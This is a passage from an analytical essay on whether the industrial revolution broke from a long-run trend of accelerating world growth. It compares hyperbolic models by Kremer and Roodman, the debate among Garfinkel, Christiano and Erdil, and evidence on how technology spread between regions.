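| 1500 to 1700 | 0.36 |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.53 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.50 |
| 1900 to 1960 | 0.47 |

The rule fits population growth well from 1700 to 1960. But population grew at well under half the rate the rule implies in the first millennium, and at more than four times that rate before AD 1. If population had grown by the rule without setbacks from 170 million in AD 1, it would have become infinite around 1120.

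Kremer expected setbacks, and in his table he notes the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the seventeenth century. He also used a Chow test to check for a break in 1800. He found none in the full sample, but did find one when he left out the years after 1960, when population growth levelled off as incomes rose. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive around the industrial revolution. His model is therefore compatible with a partial break.

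His best evidence for the idea mechanism does not depend on growth rates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they did. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The pattern is striking, but it comes from only five regions, which differed in much besides size.

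Kremer also considered a weaker link between population and growth, proposed by the economist Charles Jones. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the same percentage growth takes more inventions as technology advances. With α at one third, population growth is proportional to N^(2/3), so growth still accelerates, but less steeply.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

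Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, let the data decide how steeply growth accelerates. His equation for world output y is

growth rate = s × y^B + random shocks

The number s sets the overall speed, and growth accelerates if B is above zero. The full model has four parameters, half as many as either of Hanson's models. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from output since 10,000 BC.

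Without the shocks, one can calculate when output becomes infinite. The yearly increase in output is the growth rate times output:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Dividing by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting level y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B × s × t

As output grows, the left side shrinks towards zero. The right side reaches zero after a finite time:

t* = 1 ÷ (B × s × y₀^B) = 1 ÷ (B × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. An economy growing at 3% a year would become infinite in 33 years if B = 1 and in about 61 years if B = 0.55. If B = 0, there is no such date. Infinite output is impossible, so any such model must stop working before t*. Roodman suggests one reason, which is that real innovations take time to spread.

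The same equation determines how much output must grow before the doubling time falls to a quarter. The growth rate has to quadruple, so y^B must quadruple, and output must grow by a factor of

4^(1/B) = 2^(2/B)

That is 2/B doublings. It takes two doublings, or fourfold growth, with B = 1, and about 3.6 doublings, or a little over twelvefold growth, with B = 0.55. The twelvefold figure is the one used at the start of this section.

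Shocks matter because their effects last. A plague reduces output, which slows growth and delays the next acceleration. Roodman simulated history thousands of times, starting from conditions in 10,000 BC. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 1527, but in one it did so by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations.

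This good overall fit does not show that the industrial revolution was on trend, because Roodman had used the industrial revolution to fit the model. He therefore ran a stricter test:

1. Fit the model only to output up to 1700.
2. Simulate many paths from 1700 to 1820.
3. Check where actual output in 1820 falls among them.

Output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile. If an equally low result would have been just as surprising, the p value is about 0.1, meaning that a correct model would miss by at least this much about one time in ten. On its own, this is weak evidence of a break.

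Roodman then repeated the test for later dates, each time adding the data up to the previous date. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, each result would be independent of the last, and three consecutive results that high would occur anywhere in his 14 tests about 1% of the time. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, even compared with a trend that was already accelerating.

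Roodman's four most recent results, all since 1990, were low. His fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047 and implies growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019, but growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7%. The industrial revolution is the great anomaly and recent decades are ordinary when growth is compared with a constant rate, but the industrial revolution and the recent steadiness are both moderate anomalies relative to Roodman's trend.

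### The doubling test on world output

The doubling test doesn't require a fitted curve. It requires that before output doubles in n years, it has already completed a doubling in 4n years or less. Published series for world output before 1800 are mostly population series, so Kremer's population table can stand in for output up to that date.

| World population, millions | Dates | Years to double |
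|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 10,000 to 3800 BC | 6,200 |
| 8 to 16 | 3800 to 2800 BC | 1,000 |
| 16 to 32 | 2800 to 1720 BC | 1,070 |
| 32 to 64 | 1720 to 820 BC | 900 |
| 64 to 128 | 820 to 320 BC | 500 |
| 128 to 256 | 320 BC to AD 960 | 1,280 |
| 256 to 512 | 960 to 1575 | 610 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 1575 to 1822 | 250 |

The only clear failure is the earliest case, where the first thousand-year doubling began in 4000 BC but the population had grown by only about 60% over the previous 4,000 years. AI Impacts similarly found that DeLong's output series failed only before 3000 BC. The failure might reflect the spread of farming, but the figures for this period are little better than guesses.

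Later doublings pass, though sometimes narrowly. The first 150-year doubling of population began around 1725. The population had grown by a factor of 2.01 over the previous 600 years, just enough to pass. A faster doubling in antiquity would also be enough by itself if we trusted the figures.

Hanson's flexible model narrowly fails the test at the same length. In his fitted curve, the first 150-year doubling of output begins around 1614, after 600 years in which output grew by a factor of 1.86, just short of doubling. The historical figures pass the test and Hanson's sequence of growth modes fails it, but a 10% error in the medieval population could reverse either result, so we cannot use the doubling test to determine whether the industrial revolution was a new mode.

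As its other check, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the doubling time of DeLong's world output against the level of output, on logarithmic axes. If growth follows Roodman's equation without shocks, the points lie on a downward-sloping straight line, which is steeper when B is larger. AI Impacts finds, in what it calls a very crude analysis, that the industrial revolution lies almost perfectly on the line.

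That is evidence against a jump in growth far beyond what we would predict from output. It is weaker evidence that the rules stayed the same, because the graph leaves out brief periods of negative growth, which would have been far from the line. Its horizontal axis also shows output instead of time, so a thousand years of stagnation take up almost no space.

### Nielsen's claim that there was no takeoff

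*Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs in the Gross Domestic Product* (Nielsen 2016) argues that no takeoff ever happened. It disputes the economist Oded Galor's account of a long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff, around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 elsewhere. Nielsen fitted hyperbolic curves to Maddison's output estimates for the world and its main regions. He found steady hyperbolic growth and concluded that the industrial revolution had not changed the path of output even in Western Europe.

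His method uses the reciprocal of output. If growth is proportional to output, then

1/Y = 1/Y₀ − k × t

so a graph of 1/Y against time is a straight line. Nielsen is right that a hyperbolic curve can look like stagnation followed by a takeoff even though nothing changed along the way. He is also right that slow early growth is not the same as no growth.

But the reciprocal graph makes a break after 1800 hard to see. Output rose from $68 billion in AD 1 to $741 billion in 1820, so the line falls 91% of the way to zero by 1820. The 99-fold increase in output since then fits within the last 9% of the vertical axis.

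A better check is to calculate k separately for each period, as the table of growth per billion people does for population. If one hyperbola described history since AD 1, those figures would be constant, but they rise from 0.21 in the first millennium to 0.53 in the eighteenth century. Growth therefore accelerated about two and a half times as much as the rise in population alone can explain. Nielsen used Maddison's output series instead, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Maddison drew heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer for his estimates before 1500.

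Nielsen's definition also excludes much of what other researchers mean by a break. He counts a takeoff only if growth begins from stagnation, at the date Galor gave. He accepts that output moved to a faster path in Africa around 1820 and in Asia around 1950, but calls these changes "from growth to growth". By that standard, even a tripling of the growth rate would not count as a takeoff. His curves are evidence against complete stagnation before 1750, but they do not rule out a departure from the earlier growth trend.

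### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman debated these models in 2020 in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* They agreed that growth rose around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel therefore thought the important evidence was what happened earlier, because only the continuous acceleration view implies that growth had been rising all along.

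Garfinkel fitted the equation

population growth rate = a × P^b

to world population P from 10,000 BC to 1700. He found that b was somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which means exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of one. As he added later data, b did not become clearly positive until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was positive for most of the earlier dates too, but this depended mainly on a single figure for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

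He also explained why fitting a trend to all of history does not settle the matter. Suppose population did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterwards. A regression would give a clearly positive b, even though the growth rate had changed only once. Kremer's regression over a million years could have the same problem.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether b equals one. Growth accelerates, and eventually becomes infinite, for any b above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero was the more important question. Garfinkel's interval is much weaker evidence against Roodman than against Kremer, because it ends just below 0.55 and Roodman's estimate is for output, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable.

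Christiano thought the regression was the wrong tool, because growth rates over short periods are very noisy. He preferred to compare long stretches. If output grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown over that time by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

Nobody believes it grew nearly that much. The usual population figures imply about 43-fold growth. So even with very poor data, growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it.

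The argument is sensitive to both of its dates. Christiano noted that if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is much easier to believe. Population figures have the same problem. If 255 million people lived in AD 1, the higher figure considered earlier, population grew more slowly from then to 1500 than it had before. Growth from AD 1 to 1700 was still faster than before AD 1, since extending the later rate back over 10,000 years gives about 170-fold growth, compared with the 64-fold growth implied by the population estimates. The evidence for early acceleration then comes from the two centuries after 1500, which supporters of a phase transition can count as part of the transition.

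Garfinkel replied that, besides finding a fast period, one has to show that it was faster than random variation would produce. This requires a model of the noise.

### Parameters and prior plausibility

Christiano argued that continuous acceleration should be favored when the evidence is unclear. Three separate exponentials have more parameters than Roodman's model, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Someone who finds "a few growth eras" plausible must also divide that probability among all the possible sets of dates and growth rates, so each set gets only a little.

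One common rule for setting this penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, adds the logarithm of the number of data points for each parameter. With Hanson's 54 points, this is about 4 per parameter, so even six extra parameters add only 24. Reducing the average error from 10% for the smooth hyperbola to 1.8% for his four modes improves the score by about 185, if the averages represent the individual errors well. The four modes therefore still score better than the smooth hyperbola after the penalty for their extra parameters.

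Christiano, however, agreed that population was very noisy and was not defending a smooth trend. He wanted to compare Roodman's model with a sequence of exponentials that also included noise. He expected Roodman's model to do better, even on the long population series for China, but he had not done the calculation. Comparing these two noisy models would be much more informative than Hanson's comparison.

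Christiano also asked why anyone should favour separate eras. He thought the idea came from a folk sense that farming and industry were revolutions, and that Garfinkel could not reject guesswork in population figures while relying on similar guesswork himself. Garfinkel called this a fair point, but he found it hard to believe that the same process drove growth among foragers, farmers and industrial workers. Nomadic foragers could hardly accumulate capital. Farmers depended on land and on energy from plants, and organised research played almost no part in their growth.

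Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely. If seven things affect growth and each changes at a different time, growth changes gradually, so a jump requires them to change together. Garfinkel answered that they apparently did change within a few centuries, and that historians offer reasons why one change led to another. In Robert Allen's account, a trade boom raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Garfinkel admitted that such accounts were never entirely satisfying.

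Roodman pointed out that economists use "technology" to cover anything that raises output from given inputs, including institutions and culture. The technology term in Kremer's model, A, therefore already includes some of what Garfinkel thought the model was missing. Larger populations may also try out more institutions, just as they try out more tools, but Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate as ideas do.

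They also disagreed about the years after 1500. Christiano said that growth rose continuously in that period and that three exponentials fitted it terribly. Garfinkel saw no reason to expect a transition lasting several centuries to look like a sum of exponentials, especially in world totals, since new methods reach different regions at different times. American crops such as maize and potatoes had also caused a surge in population that might never have happened otherwise.

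### Correlated errors

Roodman's main criticism was that nobody had said clearly what a bad fit would look like. Any curve at all fits the data if one writes

output = curve + error

and allows the error to be anything. The model becomes testable only when it limits the errors, usually by requiring them to be independent of one another. A wrong curve tends to leave long runs of errors in the same direction. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps growing, for example, every later error will be positive.

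He thought Garfinkel had been too quick to dismiss Kremer, who did check his regression errors, though the results were not entirely reassuring. The Durbin-Watson statistic, a standard measure of correlation between successive errors, is 2 when they are uncorrelated. Kremer's main regression gave 1.10, which implies a correlation of about 0.45. He suggested that a break around 200 BC might be responsible.

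Roodman's model has the same weakness. Its results include three high ones in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and four low ones since 1990. Christiano said that the model treats successive doublings as independent, although stagnation is more likely after a stagnant period. This makes its range of predicted takeoff dates too narrow. It also means that the 1% probability of three high results in a row is evidence against independent shocks as well as against a constant rule. If centuries of high growth tend to follow one another, the nineteenth century's growth could have occurred without any change in B.

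Garfinkel accepted that he had never said what would count as confirmation, and then proposed a standard. With accurate population data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic model of the noise, b should not be significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his own interval, which used an earlier start date and a simpler noise model, was about 0.5, so the result was borderline. He put little weight on it because the data were so poor.

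By the end, Garfinkel considered a phase transition and noisy hyperbolic growth at least comparably plausible. Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano but accepted that accelerations may be best seen as episodes. He had not found a simple set of equations that produces such episodes. A sequence of exponentials does not provide one, because it implies that every later growth mode was present from the beginning but too small to measure.

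## Separating the spread of technology between regions from faster growth

World output is the sum of the outputs of regions that industrialised at different times. Its growth rate rises when a region starts to grow faster, but also when a fast-growing region becomes a larger share of the total, even if no region speeds up. Economists call the second case a composition effect. It can make a sudden break in one region look like a gradual worldwide acceleration, so a smooth world series is only weak evidence that no region had a sudden break.

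### A two-region example

Suppose every region grows by 0.1% a year, and one of them, the leader, produces 2% of world output. In year 0 the leader's growth jumps to 2% and stays there, while the rest of the world carries on as before. World growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each region's share of output:

world growth = s × 2% + (1 − s) × 0.1%

Here, s is the leader's share. At first, the leader's growth rate rises twentyfold, but world growth rises by only 0.04 percentage points, to 0.14%. This increase is far smaller than the error in any estimate of early world output.

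After that, world growth rises only as fast as the leader's share. The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's grows at the difference between the two growth rates (treating growth as compounding continuously):

s ÷ (1 − s) = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × e^(0.019 × t)

After 100 years the leader produces 12% of world output, and world growth is 0.33%. World growth reaches 1% only after about 200 years, when the leader's share is 47%.

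If the leader instead jumps to 12% growth, the 0.019 in the formula becomes 0.119. The leader's share then reaches half of world output in about 33 years instead of 205, and world growth climbs from 0.34% to 6% in that time. The leader's growth rate changes overnight in both cases, but the change in the world total looks sudden rather than gradual in this one because the leader grows faster afterwards.

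The doubling test can therefore give different results for the leader and the world. The leader that grows at 2% fails for n = 50, because its output grew by only 22% in the 200 years before its first 50-year doubling began. World output passes for n = 50, because it grew 2.8-fold in the 200 years before its own first 50-year doubling, but it fails for some larger values, such as n = 100. When the leader grows at 12%, even world output fails for n = 10.

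A composition effect can also look like hyperbolic growth. In the example with the 2% leader, no region's growth rate changes after year 0, yet between years 50 and 300 world output grows 8.7-fold and its growth rate rises 8.9-fold. A researcher with figures for only those two dates would conclude that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as in Kremer's model.

More frequent observations would reveal the difference. If growth is proportional to output raised to the power b, a true hyperbola has the same b throughout. In the example, b falls from about 4 between years 50 and 100 to 1.3 between years 150 and 200 and 0.2 between years 250 and 300. Estimates of world output before 1800 are probably too rough to show such a decline.

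### Adoption and catch-up growth

Other regions eventually adopt the leader's techniques, which changes the curve again. Suppose the rest of the world consists of early followers, who produce 18% of world output and adopt the techniques in year 50, and late followers, who produce 80% and adopt them in year 150. Everyone starts with the same output per person, and population is constant.

In the simplest version, a region grows at 2% from the year it adopts. But a follower can often grow faster than the leader, because it can buy or copy machines that others spent decades inventing. In the version with catch-up growth, each follower grows at 4% until its output per person matches the leader's, then at 2%.

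| Year | World growth if nobody adopts | With adoption | With adoption and catch-up growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 50 | 0.20% | 0.53% | 0.88% |
| 100 | 0.33% | 0.91% | 1.29% |
| 150 | 0.60% | 2.00% | 2.38% |
| 200 | 1.01% | 2.00% | 2.77% |
| 250 | 1.43% | 2.00% | 3.26% |
| 300 | 1.73% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

The figures for years 50 and 150 are for just after a group adopts. In the last column, world growth reaches 2.4% just before the early followers catch up in year 97, then drops to 1.3%. It peaks at 3.6% just before the late followers catch up in year 292, then drops to 2%. The world total alone would show several accelerations and slowdowns, although the leader has grown at exactly 2% since year 0. The steps are sharp because each group adopts in a single year. If dozens of countries adopted at different dates, the steps would merge into a long rise followed by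 a decline.

A simple breakdown separates these causes. Between any two dates,

change in world growth = sum of (average share × change in growth rate) + sum of (average growth rate × change in share)

where each sum runs over all regions. The first sum is the effect of regions speeding up or slowing down, and the second is the composition effect. If nobody adopts, world growth rises by 0.81 percentage points between years 50 and 200, all of it from composition. With catch-up growth, it rises by 1.48 points between years 100 and 200, almost all of it because the late followers speed up. The leader's own growth contributes nothing to either increase.

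The example assumes that the regions do not affect one another, but they did. According to *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* (Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson, 2012), the countries that later became the poor periphery, including those of Asia, produced most of the world's industrial goods in the mid-eighteenth century. As shipping and railways became cheaper, European factory goods displaced some of that production. The leader's growth can therefore hold back industry elsewhere for a time, which further delays the acceleration of the total.

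### How long adoption took

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on the spread of techniques. It covers 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries, and traces each country's use of a technology over time, relative to the size of its economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but some lie further to the right because the country started later, and some lie lower because it never used the technology as much. The horizontal distance between curves measures the adoption lag, and the vertical distance measures what Comin and Mestieri call the intensity of use.

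They estimated the common shape of the curves from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and then estimated the position of every other country's curve. They kept the 65% of estimates that were precise and did not imply that a country had adopted a technology well before its invention.

The average lag was 42 years, but it was 130 years for mechanised spindles, 110 for steam and motor ships, 49 for telephones and 6 for the internet. Lags fell everywhere, and they fell fastest outside the West. Although poorer countries began using new inventions sooner, they fell further behind in how intensively they used them. The table gives the values implied by the fitted trends for an invention at the start and end of the period.

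| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to the West | 55% | 24% |

The fall in adoption lags may be somewhat exaggerated. A country that had not adopted a recent invention when the data ended has no lag to measure, so the slowest adopters of new technologies are missing.

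Comin and Mestieri then used these trends to simulate economic growth. They assumed that growth at the technological frontier, the best techniques available anywhere, jumped in 1765 from a preindustrial rate to one that would eventually produce 2% growth in output per person. In the simulation, Western growth does not rise until about 1830 and reaches 2% in 1900. Growth in the rest of the world starts to rise around 1870 and is still 1.5% in 2000. Adoption lags account for part of the delay. The rest comes from a composition effect within each country, since new technologies produce only a small part of output at first.

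They also tried a frontier whose growth rate rose linearly over a hundred years instead of jumping. The transition was slower in all countries but looked similar. The income gap between the West and the rest grew by a factor of 3.1 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 2.95 when the growth rate jumped and 3.9 in the historical estimates. It is therefore hard to date a technological break from output, because a sudden change in invention and one that took a century can leave almost the same record.

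Comin and Mestieri assumed that the frontier jumped in 1765, so the simulation is not evidence that it did. The simulated West also grows too slowly between 1820 and 1913, at 0.80% a year compared with 1.21% in Maddison's figures. This West is an average of 17 countries, including Japan, so the 65-year delay is not an estimate for Britain, where many of the techniques originated.

### When poorer countries industrialised

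Bénétrix and colleagues collected industrial output data, mostly for manufacturing, from as many countries as they could, with 31 for 1870–1889, rising to 175 for 1990–2007. They estimated each country's growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of its output, then averaged the rates within each region. The leaders in the table are Britain, Germany and the United States, and all figures are in percent per year.

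| Period | Leaders | Southern and eastern Europe | Latin America | Asia | Middle East and North Africa | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1889 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | no data |
| 1890–1913 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 | no data |
| 1920–1938 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 1950–1972 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 1973–1989 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
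| 1990–2007 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Poorer regions began to grow faster than the leaders at different times: southern and eastern Europe and Latin America from the 1870s, Asia after 1890, and the Middle East and Africa between the world wars. Most of them grew fastest in 1950–1972 and then slowed, as followers do in the catch-up example. But the leaders also boomed in those years and then slowed, so catching up cannot be the whole explanation.

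Bénétrix and colleagues also recorded the first year in which each country's industry had grown by more than 5% a year over the previous decade. Russia and Finland reached this threshold in 1880, Chile in 1881, Japan in 1899, China in 1900, South Africa in 1924, Turkey in 1931 and Egypt in 1962. The measured pace of diffusion depends heavily on whether one counts countries or people. By 1913 only 10% of Asian countries had reached the threshold, but those countries held 42% of Asia's population in 2007.

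These dates are probably too late for many countries. In 43% of cases, a country reached the threshold in the first year the data allowed, so its fast growth may have begun before its records did. The figures for the earliest periods also leave out countries with no industrial statistics. These countries probably had little modern industry, so leaving them out makes the early regional averages too high.

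Fast industrial growth could also have very little effect on a country's total output. China's manufacturing grew by 7.8% a year in 1890–1913. If manufacturing is 5% of an economy and grows at 8% while everything else grows at 0.5%, total output grows by less than 0.9%. A new industry's growth can therefore be hard to see in national output, because of the same composition effect that obscures a leading region's growth in world output.

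Differences in when countries began to grow may be enough to explain much of the global pattern of growth. Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, simulated a world in which countries take off at different dates as technology spreads, and found that its trends in average income growth and inequality matched the historical record well. Comin and Mestieri object that a country in this model either does not grow at all or converges strongly on the leaders, whereas many real countries adopted modern techniques and still fell further behind. Lucas (2009), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, predicted convergence only among economies open to trade. This allows for countries that stay behind, but makes the theory harder to apply to periods when many economies were closed.

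Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, tested whether people needed written technical knowledge in their own language to adopt the new British techniques, which could explain why only some countries were able to. If so, countries with such books should have begun to specialise in the industries that could benefit most from those techniques. They found this shift in countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge, but not elsewhere.

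Japan provides the clearest test because its government sponsored a huge effort to translate technical works in the late nineteenth century. An earlier version of *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2024) reports that the same shift began in Japan only after this effort. Another version dates the turning point to when Japan had as much written technical knowledge as Germany had in 1870. From then on, productivity grew faster in the industries that could use Western knowledge. This timing is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor countries, which differ in many other ways. But Japan also changed its laws, schools and trade in these decades, so the translations may not explain all of the faster growth.

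Japan went from exporting mainly raw materials to mainly manufactures in under fifteen years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), a blog post about this research. Its industrial growth rose more gradually, from 3.0% a year in 1870–1889 to 5.3% in 1890–1913 and 6.7% between the wars, according to Bénétrix and colleagues. The change was a sharp break for Japan, but it came about a century after the inventions it relied on, and in world output it would appear as a small part of a long acceleration.

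### Can regional spread explain the gradual acceleration?

Ege Erdil used regional spread to defend the phase transition view. One awkward feature of Hanson's flexible model is that industry becomes the largest part of the world economy only in 2020. In the discussion of his essay for the Metaculus contest, Erdil argued that the model was fitting the spread of industry from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe, to countries Europeans had settled, and then to Japan. On this account, 2020 is when industry finished spreading, not when industrial growth began.

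Paul Christiano replied that the idea that a new kind of growth spread from Britain did not fit the data well. In Hanson's fit, the industrial mode grows by about 12% a year, whereas British growth was below 1% at the start of the industrial revolution. If industrial growth had begun in Britain at its full rate and then spread, Britain should have been the first to grow by about 12% a year.

Erdil answered that the normal rate of industrial growth is about 3%, and countries that grew much faster were catching up. *What Was the Industrial Revolution?* (Lucas 2017) similarly distinguishes economies that routinely grow by 2% a year from those growing at much higher "catch-up" rates. Christiano thought even 3% was too high for Britain, which as far as he knew did not reach that rate until the twentieth century. He cited Crafts and Mills's estimates, which put British growth in 1781 closer to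 1% than to its later average of 2%. He also asked whether the transition had already happened by 1476, since growth of 0.6% a year was very fast for a farming society.

Erdil placed the start of the transition in the first half of the seventeenth century and its end around 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars. A clear break in British output per person in the mid-seventeenth century had helped to convince him that something discontinuous had happened, but he now thought the Civil War might have caused that break, because it did not appear in total output. He also conceded that the British figures were evidence against a phase transition and for a smoother model, and that the spread of technology between regions could not by itself explain why growth rose so gradually.

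He still believed that the spread of technology between regions explained much of the gradual rise in *world* output. He gave up only the simplest version of the phase transition view, in which each mode grows at a constant rate and the total is their sum. A transition could still be a change in the rules of growth even if it was gradual in the region where it began.

The two-region example suggests that Erdil and Christiano were each partly right. A leader growing at 12% would have dominated the world economy within decades. Hanson's flexible version avoids this only by stretching the industrial transition over about 430 years. That length may well reflect the spread of industry between regions, as Erdil supposed. But if so, 12% is not the growth rate of any actual leader, as Christiano objected, and there is little reason to expect the world economy to reach it once industry has finished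 spreading.

They also disagreed about how steady the leader's growth had been. Erdil thought that two centuries of roughly constant growth in output per person in Britain and the United States were hard to reconcile with a hyperbolic model. Christiano pointed out that output per person in Britain was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000. Average growth therefore roughly doubled, from about 0.8% a year in the nineteenth century to 1.6% in the twentieth. He acknowledged that a hyperbolic model would have predicted roughly a fourfold rise in the growth rate. He also thought Britain was a better choice of leader for the nineteenth century than the United States, which was gaining from catch-up growth and new territory.

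Erdil eventually accepted that a hyperbolic model with random shocks might predict year-to-year growth better, especially while industry was spreading. But he still did not trust it on the question he cared about most, which was how likely output is to grow more than eightfold in the next T years if it has just taken T years to double. He counted two periods when this had happened, around the arrival of farming and of industry. Christiano counted at most one, and thought that one relied on guesses about early populations. He also said that whenever he had compared the two kinds of model, a mixture of exponentials did significantly worse. He added that these comparisons suffered because no supporter of separate growth eras had written down a precise model to test.

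### Looking inside Britain

A defender of the phase transition view could reply that Britain was also a mixture of fast and slow regions. Komlos quotes the historian François Crouzet, who located the industrial revolution in south Lancashire, parts of Yorkshire and the East Midlands, Birmingham, and the Black Country. East Anglia, Westmorland and Cornwall did not industrialise. The change was also limited to a narrow range of industries. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, puts the modern sector at perhaps 10% of the labour force. Most of the gains in productivity and wages came late, by some accounts only in the mid-1840s.

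A composition effect could therefore make British growth look gradual too. If a tenth of the economy jumps to 4% growth while the rest remains at 0.6%, total growth is 0.94% at first and takes 54 years to reach 2%. This is close to the slow rise that Christiano described.

But any smooth series can be explained as a sudden break in one place that then spread. If growth in Britain accelerated gradually, a defender of this view can place the break in Lancashire, and if Lancashire also accelerated gradually, in the cotton mills. At a small enough scale almost every new technique arrives suddenly, because at some point someone uses it for the first time. The claim becomes testable only if its defender names the region or industry in advance and shows that growth there was steady before the break and fast afterwards. For Lancashire, this would require a regional output series that begins long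 before the first mills.

### Does the local origin of the revolution point to a phase transition?

Ben Garfinkel made a different argument, based on geography, in the comments on his own essay. British inventors produced a vastly disproportionate share of the key inventions of the industrial revolution. China seems to have made almost no technical progress in the same period, though it was similarly advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people. Economic historians generally doubt that any country other than Britain and perhaps its close neighbours was about to industrialise on its own.

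This is consistent with conditions in one economy setting off self-sustaining growth that then spread. It is harder to explain if growth depends mainly on the number of people who can have ideas. Garfinkel quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues in his textbook that theories based on scale can describe the world as a whole but do not explain where modern growth began. Erdil added that, even within Europe, a theory based on population would have predicted that it would begin in France or Spain.

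The evidence on diffusion strengthens this argument. The average lag of 130 years for mechanised spindles suggests that useful knowledge travelled slowly. If so, each region depended largely on its own inventors, and China should have been ahead. If ideas had travelled quickly, Britain's small size would not have mattered, but the rest of the world should have accelerated soon after Britain did.

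Supporters of continuous acceleration can answer that their model describes the world only roughly. When Erdil raised details of this kind, Christiano replied that a low-resolution model with a lot of noise could accommodate them. Some region had to industrialise first, and institutions, coal or luck could have decided which. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of the world total. But the more local conditions decided the timing, the less we can rely on world population to predict when growth will accelerate. However, the industrial revolution began only once, so we cannot tell whether it had an unusual local cause or began where it did by chance.

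Komlos rejects the premise that the revolution was so local. He calls it pan-European and points out that many regions expanded at once, including Alsace, Bohemia, Flanders, Saxony and the highlands around Zurich. The industrial workforce of Bohemia and Moravia grew by 4% a year between 1760 and 1800, faster than Britain's. French output per person grew about as fast as Britain's in the eighteenth century. Britain led in cotton, steel and steam engines, but not in silk, linen, glass or porcelain. London papermakers tried to learn the secrets of French, Dutch and Italian producers.

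He also argues that Britain's lead was brief. By the 1830s cotton producers in Alsace and Switzerland were almost level with those in Lancashire, and some Swiss machines were better than English ones. In his view, the Continent could not have caught up so quickly if it had been far behind in 1760.

Japan's later experience weakens that inference. A country can start well behind and industrialise within a few decades once it has access to the necessary knowledge, and the Continent was much closer to Britain than Japan was. Quick catch-up is therefore compatible with a British break followed by imitation. The growth of Bohemia's workforce is also ambiguous. It measures the number of workers, not how much each produced, and a small industry can grow fast without changing the economy much.

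The French figures are more persuasive because they cover a whole economy with about four times England's population. If France and Britain grew equally fast per person before either had many factories, something other than British inventions was raising incomes in both. This is evidence against accounts that depend on circumstances found only in Britain, such as high wages combined with cheap coal, but not against a phase transition across western Europe. Komlos himself considers the rate of technical progress after 1760 unprecedented.

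He prefers to treat the period as the latest and strongest of several European upswings. For the same reason, he would compare it with the boom of the late sixteenth century, not with the relative stagnation just before it. That comparison requires output figures for the same regions in both periods, which exist for few of the regions he lists.

### Testing the leader, the followers and the total

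A researcher can keep these questions apart by running the tests in the following order.

1. Choose the leading region before calculating its growth, and keep its borders fixed. Picking whichever region grew fastest in each period exaggerates the break. If leadership later passes to another country, as it passed from Britain to the United States, report both series.
2. Test the leader against its own earlier growth. This is the best available evidence about whether new techniques changed growth suddenly where they first appeared. If the leader contains both fast and slow districts, repeat the test on smaller areas where the data allow.
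3. Line up the followers by the year in which each adopted the techniques, not by calendar year. If each one accelerated sharply at its own date, an average by calendar year will show a slow rise, while an average by years since adoption will show the break.
4. Compare each follower's output per person with the leader's. Growth faster than the leader's in a country that is still well behind is probably catch-up growth, and it should slow as the gap closes. It is not evidence that the frontier has accelerated.
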